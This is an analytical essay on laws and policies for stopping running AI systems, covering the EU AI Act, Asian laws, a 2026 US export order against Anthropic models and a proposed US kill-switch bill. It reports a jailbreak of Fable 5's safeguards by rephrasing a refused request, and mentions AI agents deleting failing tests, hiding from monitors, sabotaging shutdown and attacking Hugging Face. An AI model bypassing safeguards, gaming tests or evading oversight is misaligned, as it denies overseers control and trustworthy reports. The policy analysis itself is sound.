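The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or helping to run a power grid. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The agent in the earlier example, which buys steel and pays suppliers, is probably neither, so the Act would not require the company to be able to stop it. The Act would require the company to be able to stop an agent it used to rank job applicants.

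Article 14(4) gives the people who oversee a high-risk system two powers. Under point (d), they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case. A recruiter could, for example, interview an applicant whom the system had rejected. Under point (e), they must be able to interrupt the whole system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to build in both. The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, appoints the overseer, and Perez points out that no public authority may press the button.

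Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system against the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that even using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that the deployer depends on instructions the provider wrote and has no independent way to discover the risk. The objection is fair for faults inside the model, but less so for harm the deployer can see, such as a hiring tool that rejects every applicant over fifty. A bigger weakness is that the duty to suspend covers only the deployer's own use, so if one employer suspends the hiring tool, it keeps ranking applicants for every other employer that uses it.

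National authorities can act more widely, but slowly. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both dangerous and in breach of the Act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not, the authority itself restricts or withdraws the system. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, and Article 83 covers missing paperwork or safety marks. All three mainly concern whether a system may be on the market, but they can affect one already in use because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use".

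For general-purpose models, which many different systems can use, Article 93 lets the European Commission require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is worded as a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the stop-button requirement and the deployer's duty to suspend use, but left the authorities' powers in place.

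| Provision | Who may invoke it | Against what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(d), override | The overseer appointed by the deployer | One output or use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Article 14(4)(e), stop button | The same overseer | The running system | The same dates |
| Article 26(5), suspension | The deployer | Its own use of the system | The same dates |
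| Articles 79, 82 and 83 | The national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Mainly the system's place on the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model's place on the market | 2 August 2026 |

For now, the national authorities can use these powers in few cases. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so Articles 82 and 83 will apply to almost nothing before December 2027. Article 79 also requires a breach of the Act, and until then the main possible breaches are engaging in a prohibited practice and failing to disclose that content came from an AI system.

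Some high-risk systems may never need a stop button, because those that reach the market before the new dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without a stop button. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendments also took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

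The clearest gain is that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office oversees an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority generally oversees a start-up's agent that runs on the same model. The AI Office can inspect premises and order the company to explain its system. If the company defies a corrective order, the AI Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year would owe up to €500,000 a day. A daily penalty is harder to accept as a cost of doing business than a single fine, but the process can still be slow, because the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a suspected breach reported by a national authority.

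Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop a system. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original provider then loses that status, even if it still runs the underlying model. It must cooperate with the new provider, but Perez notes that the Act aims this cooperation at pre-sale approval and does not mention stopping the system.

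### Korea, Vietnam and China

Of these countries, only South Korea has a law that lets a government agency request the emergency shutdown of a running AI system before anyone is hurt, regardless of when the system went into use. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request a shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". A developer, provider or user who receives a request must comply unless there is good cause not to.

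However, nobody has to build the shutdown function. The science ministry can publish minimum safety measures that include one, but it can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company could argue that lacking the function is good cause for not using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to build a shutdown function, more than five years after the shutdown article was enacted. It also lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

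Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because so many agencies share it. California gives its power to far more people, including every police officer and dispatcher in the state, but this can work because each manufacturer must answer one telephone line within 30 seconds. The lack of such a channel in Korea's law seems to be a bigger problem than the number of agencies that can give orders.

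Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. Under Article 12, if a system causes a serious incident, its developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also require suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined. However, Article 12 applies only after a serious incident has occurred.

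A temporary provision goes further for systems that were already running in March 2026. They have 12 months to comply with the law, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority can have one suspended because it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. Under these two articles, the government can therefore act earlier against an old system than against a new one until the transition ends.

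China's rules mostly aim to control information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Measures on human-like chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop it, and to keep the records. If the provider refuses to make corrections, regulators can order it to stop the service.

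These powers apply to the service a company offers to the public. If a regulator suspends a chatbot, the company could still run the same model internally or in another product the order does not cover. An agent working on the company's own network might not be part of any public service that a regulator could suspend.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company policies. He found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Three of these, the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law, provide a way to stop a running system. The stop requirements in the other four apply to a service or to a customer's use of the system.

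The survey counts a provision if it lets someone order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to interrupt it or make interruption possible. An order to end a breach also counts if obeying it could mean withdrawing the system, which is why Korea's newer act is included. Suspending a single user does not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else. The survey also excludes laws that ban a type of output, such as deepfakes, and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving.

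The last exclusion matters most because it removes California's driverless-car rules. The EU's trading rules are not among the forty either. Both sets of rules describe a stop in more detail than any of the seven. The survey is therefore good evidence that laws written specifically for AI contain little about stopping it, but weaker evidence of what the law as a whole requires operators to be able to stop.

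The fraction also depends on which entries make up the forty. By a count from Perez's table, 26 are laws or regulations that bind private operators, and 13 of those are US state statutes about the same problem, companion chatbots whose users are in distress. Treating those 13 as a single entry leaves 14, of which seven contain a stop requirement. One of the seven, California's AI Transparency Act, has little to do with danger. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

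Of the rules that apply to a running system, only Korea's and Vietnam's are already in effect. The EU's stop-button requirement and duty to suspend will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Perez also finds that no instrument in force covers the servers that run an agent's program, the chips or the power supply. A company that rents out machines therefore has no duty under these instruments to be ready to stop an agent running on them.

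American AI laws mostly require companies to report or disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an authority within 24 hours. Neither law lets that authority stop the model, though a bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order one stopped. None of the chatbot statutes requires a company to end a dangerous conversation, though under three of them it may not discourage the user from taking a break.

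Many agents have a pause or stop control anyway because users want one. Feng, Kim and colleagues examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) and found that such controls were a common design pattern. They argue that regulators should protect these controls so that developers do not remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

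### What companies promise about models already running

The major developers' safety frameworks mainly concern whether to train or release a model. Perez checked the versions in force on 4 October 2026 and found no commitment to build a way to stop a model after release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) sets out three scenarios based on what competitors do, and commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed in two of them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) provides for the company to decide before release to withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the framework's "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework's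 measures against a model that pursues the wrong goals rely on restricting what the model can access.

OpenAI came close to applying that last commitment in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

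Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard gives more detail on systems in use. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back or turn off features, and how long each change takes to reach every place the system runs. This is useful for anyone planning a stop, but it assumes the system has controls that the standard does not require. If evidence shows that a system is unfit for its purpose, discontinuing it is one of several options.

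The strongest promise is in the EU's separate, voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable. The commitment has some legal weight, because the Commission must take it into account when setting a fine.

Developers can do more to stop their models than they promise. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026, and OpenAI shut down a family of internal models the following month. But an outsider cannot hold a company to a capability it has never committed to maintain, and a company under commercial pressure can let an unused stop procedure lapse.

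### How the rules compare

The trading and vehicle rules can be specific because they cover a few known actions, such as placing an order or driving down a street, and a few companies that control those actions. General AI laws cover systems that do almost anything, so lawmakers could not name one channel for all of them. They could still write comparable rules for particular actions by agents, beginning with payments, where banks already have the controls.

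| Rule | Capacity the operator must have | Who may call for the stop | Trigger | Deadline | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | Cancel all unexecuted orders | The firm; the venue after an official suspension | An emergency | Immediate cancellation; alerts within 5 seconds | After an automatic cut-off, a designated staff member |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Reject orders before they reach the exchange | The broker | An order over the limits or apparently mistaken | Before the order enters the market | Not specified |
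| California driverless cars | Redirect the fleet; immobilise a car | Emergency officials | A sudden threat to life, health, property or essential services | 2 minutes for the fleet; 30 seconds to reach an operator | When the restriction on the area expires |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Override an output; halt in a safe state | The deployer's overseer | Left to the overseer | None | Not specified |
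| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) (from December 2027) | Suspend its own use | The deployer | Reason to think that correct use is risky | None for the suspension; notice without undue delay | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | The national authority or the AI Office | A dangerous system that breaks the Act | At most 15 working days | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commission | Left largely to the Commission | Set case by case | Not specified |
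| Korea, Article 60 | None required | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | None | Not specified |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Fix, suspend or recall the system | The developer, the provider or the state agency | A serious incident | "Promptly" for companies | The agency may require reassessment |
| China, 2026 measures | Limit or stop the service | The provider or regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a breach | None for a security threat | Not specified |

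## Whether governments or developers should hold the power to stop

The United States has no statute like Korea's that lets an official order the shutdown of a running AI system, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to get two AI models taken offline.

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

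On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it the much-quoted 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The Commerce Department's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. Willison (2026), whose script was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

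### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

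The government may have wanted that result. Thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amodei said the order meant the model could not remain available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied. If the account is right, Anthropic's inability to sort its users was useful to the government because it extended a power over exports to the whole American market.

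On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could apply this exemption because a company knows which organisation an account belongs to, even if it does not know where each user was born. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day.

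Law firms such as Greenberg Traurig now advise AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Such checks would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers. They would also make the order politically easier to impose, because the people who lost access could not vote in the United States.

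### What the two sides disagreed about

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, made the government's public case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claim that a trusted partner had shown that a user could get past the safeguards and obtain help with a working cyber weapon. In his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. According to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), officials also complained that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. That complaint is weak, because the order's testing process was not due to exist until the end of July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds fears of Chinese access to the reported reasons, but thezvi cites later reporting that these fears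 came from confusion with an incident several weeks old.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor weaknesses, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over such a narrow flaw, nobody could release a new one. Anthropic's later tests supported its claim about other models. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a weakness, all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5.

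Anthropic is not a neutral party, but the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review some code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code", a request programmers make every day, and it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

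The government could still reasonably argue that if a safeguard can be bypassed for a harmless task, the same trick might work for a harmful one, and that waiting for proof would be reckless. Thezvi, who thinks nothing went wrong, proposes an experiment that would have tested this. It would use real software with an unrepaired weakness that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot. One person would attack the software using Fable 5 and the Amazon method, without being told where to look, and others would try with the weaker models. If Fable 5 gave its user no advantage, that would show the bypass had not released the dangerous ability.

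Nobody has published such a test. The closest thing came afterwards, when the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers found both the original and improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That makes an 18-day emergency withdrawal hard to defend, though a shorter one, while the centre ran its tests, would have been easier to justify. Anthropic could also have offered a shorter withdrawal itself. Thezvi thinks the government's evidence was nonsense, but that the company should have taken the model down while it argued.

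#### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cites two provisions as the order's legal basis, although Perez describes that basis as unstated. One provision allows temporary controls on new technology that is essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the other concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from all countries.

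US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to her home country. But a person who uses Fable 5 never receives the technology, because she gets only answers to her questions while the model's weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The rules count giving a foreigner human-readable source code as this kind of export but exclude the machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible if the controlled "technology" is the dangerous information in those answers, but he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which it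 would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it.

No court had ruled on the controls by the time they ended. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted them. Thezvi thought that Anthropic could plausibly win a case of its own, but that suing would ruin its chances of a settlement. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A company in that position will usually comply and negotiate, even if it thinks the order is unlawful, so the courts do little to restrain such a power. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that no interagency review had preceded the controls and that the law required none.

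Lutnick's letter of 30 June relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed, without setting criteria for doing so or promising notice, a hearing or an appeal.

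### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. The Department of Homeland Security would set the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an older version.

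The bill covers a developer if its system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if it offers that system to outsiders, and if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the individual model, the bill leaves a large gap, because a new model earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt until 2027 at the earliest. If it means all of a company's large models together, the bill covers the leading developers from the start. Homeland Security could settle the question, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

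The department's secretary could order a developer to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
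- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and agents do this without endangering anyone. The bill limits overuse mainly by requiring the order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

In another respect, the list is too narrow because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking skills, so OpenAI could argue that the attack that made the bill urgent was not a covered incident. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The drafters could remove the doubt by excluding only effects that stay inside the test environment.

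The bill would probably not have supported the June order either, because Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 and the model did what they asked. The secretary must also find that an incident has already occurred, so a credible warning of future harm would not be enough. This requirement limits abuse, but if the first incident is a disaster, the secretary could not use the power until after it had happened.

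#### Orders, appeals and fines

The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The developer would then have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users if possible, and confirm that it has complied. Officials would check the confirmation by audit or inspection.

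A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This is much better than what Anthropic had in June. But the bill sets no date on which an order lapses, and the secretary who issued the order would also be the first to review it.

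A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is more than the daily revenue of any model earning less than $7.3 billion a year. A developer whose model earned $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, might be able to afford the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and the developer would find it harder to treat contempt of court as a business expense.

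A worse problem is that the bill does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption makes sense for a late report, but it would also cover a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency. The company could repair the mechanism three weeks later and owe nothing. The bill should exclude shutdown mechanisms from the exemption or require regular tests so that companies find defects earlier.

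Congress had not passed the bill when Perez surveyed the field in early October. If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### The Californian bill that left the decision to developers

California's legislature passed a different arrangement in 2024. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions the developer still controlled. The developer would have decided when to do this, although the state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models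 could be just as dangerous.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers be able to stop the model? | Not beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Who can decide on a stop | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, as well as the developer | The developer, or a court |
| Who carries it out | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What must have happened | Not defined | A covered incident | Left to the developer |
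| What an objecting developer can do | Apply for a licence, or sue | Ask for reconsideration, then go to an appeals court | Contest the case in court |
| Status | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### The Trump administration's position

President Trump's administration opposes a general licensing system for AI. An executive order he signed in early June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on two new models. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. Later that month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements.

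Even without a statute, officials made the decision instead of the developers, and they had no defined trigger or duty to publish their reasons. A person who distrusts this administration, or the next one, has grounds to want a law that defines when officials may and may not stop a model.

Such a law would still let the people in office choose when to act. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes this as the catch in H.R. 9917. The June episode gives some reason for this worry. Earlier in the year, the government had tried to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Officials said this was because no other model had reached Mythos's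 level. That could be true, but the government has published no measurement of that level, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied a neutral threshold or acted on a grudge.

### Why developers should not decide alone

A developer that stops its model loses revenue immediately, while much of the harm from continuing to run it falls on other people. Suppose that stopping for a day costs the developer $10 million and its customers another $10 million in lost work. Continuing might cause $2 billion of harm, a tenth of which the developer would have to pay for. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will stop when the probability of harm exceeds $10 million ÷ $200 million, or 5 per cent. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stop at $20 million ÷ $2 billion, or 1 per cent. When the probability is between those two figures, even an honest and well-informed developer will keep running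 a model that it should stop.

It may not be well informed, either. In June, OpenAI's staff misread the agents' message board despite having every technical advantage over an outside regulator, and nobody outside the company could dispute their reading.

Even in its protest on 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. Earlier that month, Amodei had written that the government should have this power over models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The disagreement with the administration was therefore more about evidence and procedure than about whether the government should have this power.

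### What an official can get wrong

Officials have the opposite bias. An official who fails to stop a disaster will get the blame for all of it, but few people will blame her for the work customers could not do because she stopped a model. If she counts the full $2 billion of harm in the example but only a tenth of the $20 million cost of stopping, she will stop the model at a probability of 0.1 per cent. The right threshold is 1 per cent, so hers is ten times too low, while a careless developer's might be ten times too high.

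A government official also knows less about the system than its developer does. Anthropic responded to Amazon's report with a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests. Someone who understands the safeguards can make such a repair and leave the model running. The Commerce Department could only impose a licence requirement, which it applied to Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although the report was about bypassing safeguards that Mythos 5 largely did not have.

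Officials often get their information second-hand. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised broad concerns about advanced models with the government, but a White House official told Wired that Jassy had reported Fable 5's vulnerabilities directly. Either way, a technical finding passed from researchers through executives to politicians in about a day. If a telephone call can set off a shutdown, a competitor has a reason to make one. Officials should therefore have to get the underlying evidence, and have someone competent test it, before an order lasts more than a few days.

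Developers can act faster than governments when they know that something is wrong, because they can respond within minutes and need nobody's permission. A government has to learn of the problem, consult and write an order. But a developer's speed doesn't help while the developer still thinks it need not act. In June, argument rather than either side's procedures took up most of the nine hours between the telephone call and the end of access.

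#### Whether the switch becomes a target

A single government switch that could turn off every large model would be an attractive target. A hostile state that gained control of it could halt services used by hundreds of millions of people, and a company insider could do the same to one developer's services.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under H.R. 9917, the developer would carry out each order itself and the government would have no direct access to its servers. With no central switch to seize, an attacker would have to break into each company separately. The risk of attack is therefore a much weaker objection to this bill than to chips that need a licence from one issuer, because anyone who stole that issuer's signing key or disabled its servers could affect every chip.

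The remaining danger is that someone could impersonate the secretary and might persuade a developer to shut down its main product with a forged order. The bill doesn't require any particular way of proving that an order is real. The department and each developer could agree on a signed channel in advance, with a named person on each side who confirms the order by a second route. The developer could also require two employees to approve a full shutdown. Both precautions take a few minutes, which is worthwhile for a measure that can cut off a whole customer base but not for pausing a single suspicious account.

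### Users who have no say

When a US official or a US company stops a model, people in other countries lose access to it too. Keir Starmer asked the US government to exempt British nationals and companies from the June controls, and it refused. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release and was one of the few independent bodies that could have checked the US government's claim.

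H.R. 9917 would do little for such users. The developer must notify them of an order only "to the extent practicable", and only the developer may appeal. By contrast, anyone with a substantial interest could seek review of the FAA's order on the Boeing 737 MAX. Leaving the decision to developers would not help users much either. A company can withdraw a model for its own reasons, and a customer in another country would have whatever protection its contract provides.

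A fallback to an earlier model would protect users better than an appeal that takes a week. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed online, and Fable 5's users got an error message with instructions to switch to the older Opus 4.8. The interruption was a nuisance for most office work, but it was more serious for organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises similar concerns about business continuity under H.R. 9917. If the department required developers to keep an earlier version ready, as the bill invites it to consider, an official could stop a dangerous model sooner because stopping it would hurt fewer people.

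Frequent or arbitrary stops would also weaken the power to stop. According to the security expert Alex Stamos, companies responded to the June order by signing back-up contracts with suppliers outside the United States and setting up open-weight models on other hardware. Another American order would have less effect on those companies.

### Perez's middle course

Perez would divide the power to stop systems. There would be a duty to maintain the capacity to stop them at each site, and in an emergency a public authority could also order an interruption at the infrastructure level, including the cloud services on which agents run. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop must be based. Further measures, such as back-up systems that do not depend on AI, would limit the damage if the stop failed.

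An authority with the infrastructure power could have acted before anyone knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face. If the attack came from rented machines, the authority could have ordered the provider to cut them off. The provider can see which customer is renting the machines, so the same order could have helped identify the agents' owner sooner. H.R. 9917 applies only to developers, so it doesn't allow such an order.

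However, a cloud provider that cuts off a customer's machines to stop an agent may also stop unrelated systems, such as the customer's payroll. If the agent runs in a model developer's own data centre, there may be no separate provider to order. The power to give orders to infrastructure providers should therefore be limited to cases where harm is under way or imminent and no one with more precise control of the agent can be found in time. If the developer is known and responds, as Anthropic did, an order to the developer will nearly always be narrower.

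The right to evidence is the most valuable part of the proposal. In June, the two sides argued for hours about a report that, by Anthropic's account, the government had described to it only verbally. Independent evaluators with access to the report, the model and its safeguards could have run something like thezvi's experiment over a weekend. An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's monitoring records in late June, and no product to release, might have asked why the agents had built themselves a message board. She might also have missed its significance, as the staff did.

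Perez's division of the power to stop a system works only if it sets out who goes first and lets any one party act without waiting for the others. A workable version would let the developer, the host or the authority impose a short stop alone, but make extending it harder than starting it. For example, an official could order a three-day stop on a credible warning, and the order would lapse unless independent evaluators had seen the evidence and a court or tribunal had agreed to extend it. In June, this rule would have taken Fable 5 offline for a weekend instead of 18 days, unless the evaluators found that the bypass unlocked the model's dangerous abilities.

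### Evidence that would favour one side or the other

The case for giving governments the power to stop systems would be stronger if developers often kept systems running after a credible internal warning. The records that would show whether they do are mostly private. Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs from July and did not get them, and H.R. 9917 would exempt from freedom-of-information requests the non-public information that companies submit. A regulator could still publish how many serious alerts each developer had, how many led to a stop, and how many of the others preceded harm.

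Developers would have the better claim to the power to stop if officials often ordered stops that independent tests did not support. The June order looks like an example, but it is only one case, and it was made under a law designed for something else. If passed, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order. Those reports would start a record of how often stops were justified, provided that someone later tested whether the danger was real.

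Unannounced drills could measure how quickly developers and cloud providers can stop an agent, without waiting for a real failure. An authority would send the developer a signed test order to suspend a harmless agent, time the developer's confirmation, and check independently whether the agent had stopped making calls. It could send the same order to the cloud provider. If developers took minutes and providers took hours, there would be little reason to go to the provider first. If a developer confirmed the suspension while its agent was still making calls, the authority would need a second party that could cut the agent off.

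## How to halt a system safely and when it may restart

A purchasing agent that stops within a second of being told to may leave a stock record half updated, a lorry on its way to collect steel that nobody has paid for, and a helper agent still asking suppliers for quotes. People therefore disagree about whether a system should halt immediately or shut down in an orderly way. An immediate halt leaves the system no discretion, which is valuable when people want to stop it because they no longer trust it. An orderly shutdown takes longer but can prevent the harm that comes from stopping halfway through a task.

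### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. It was not written for AI agents, so the last column of the table is only an analogy.

| Category | What happens | When it suits | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Cutting power is harmless, or the controls may be faulty | End the program and revoke its credentials at once |
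| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | There is danger, but an uncontrolled stop would add to it | Wind down the work, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps its power | The machine is changing its operating mode and nobody is in danger | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm can leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. The company nevertheless uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system has a fault. This makes sense because a category 1 stop depends on the control system working properly.

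Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies, as wenglor's *Stop Category* points out. While the power is on, a fault or mistaken command could restart the machine. A paused agent with a valid bank credential has the same weakness.

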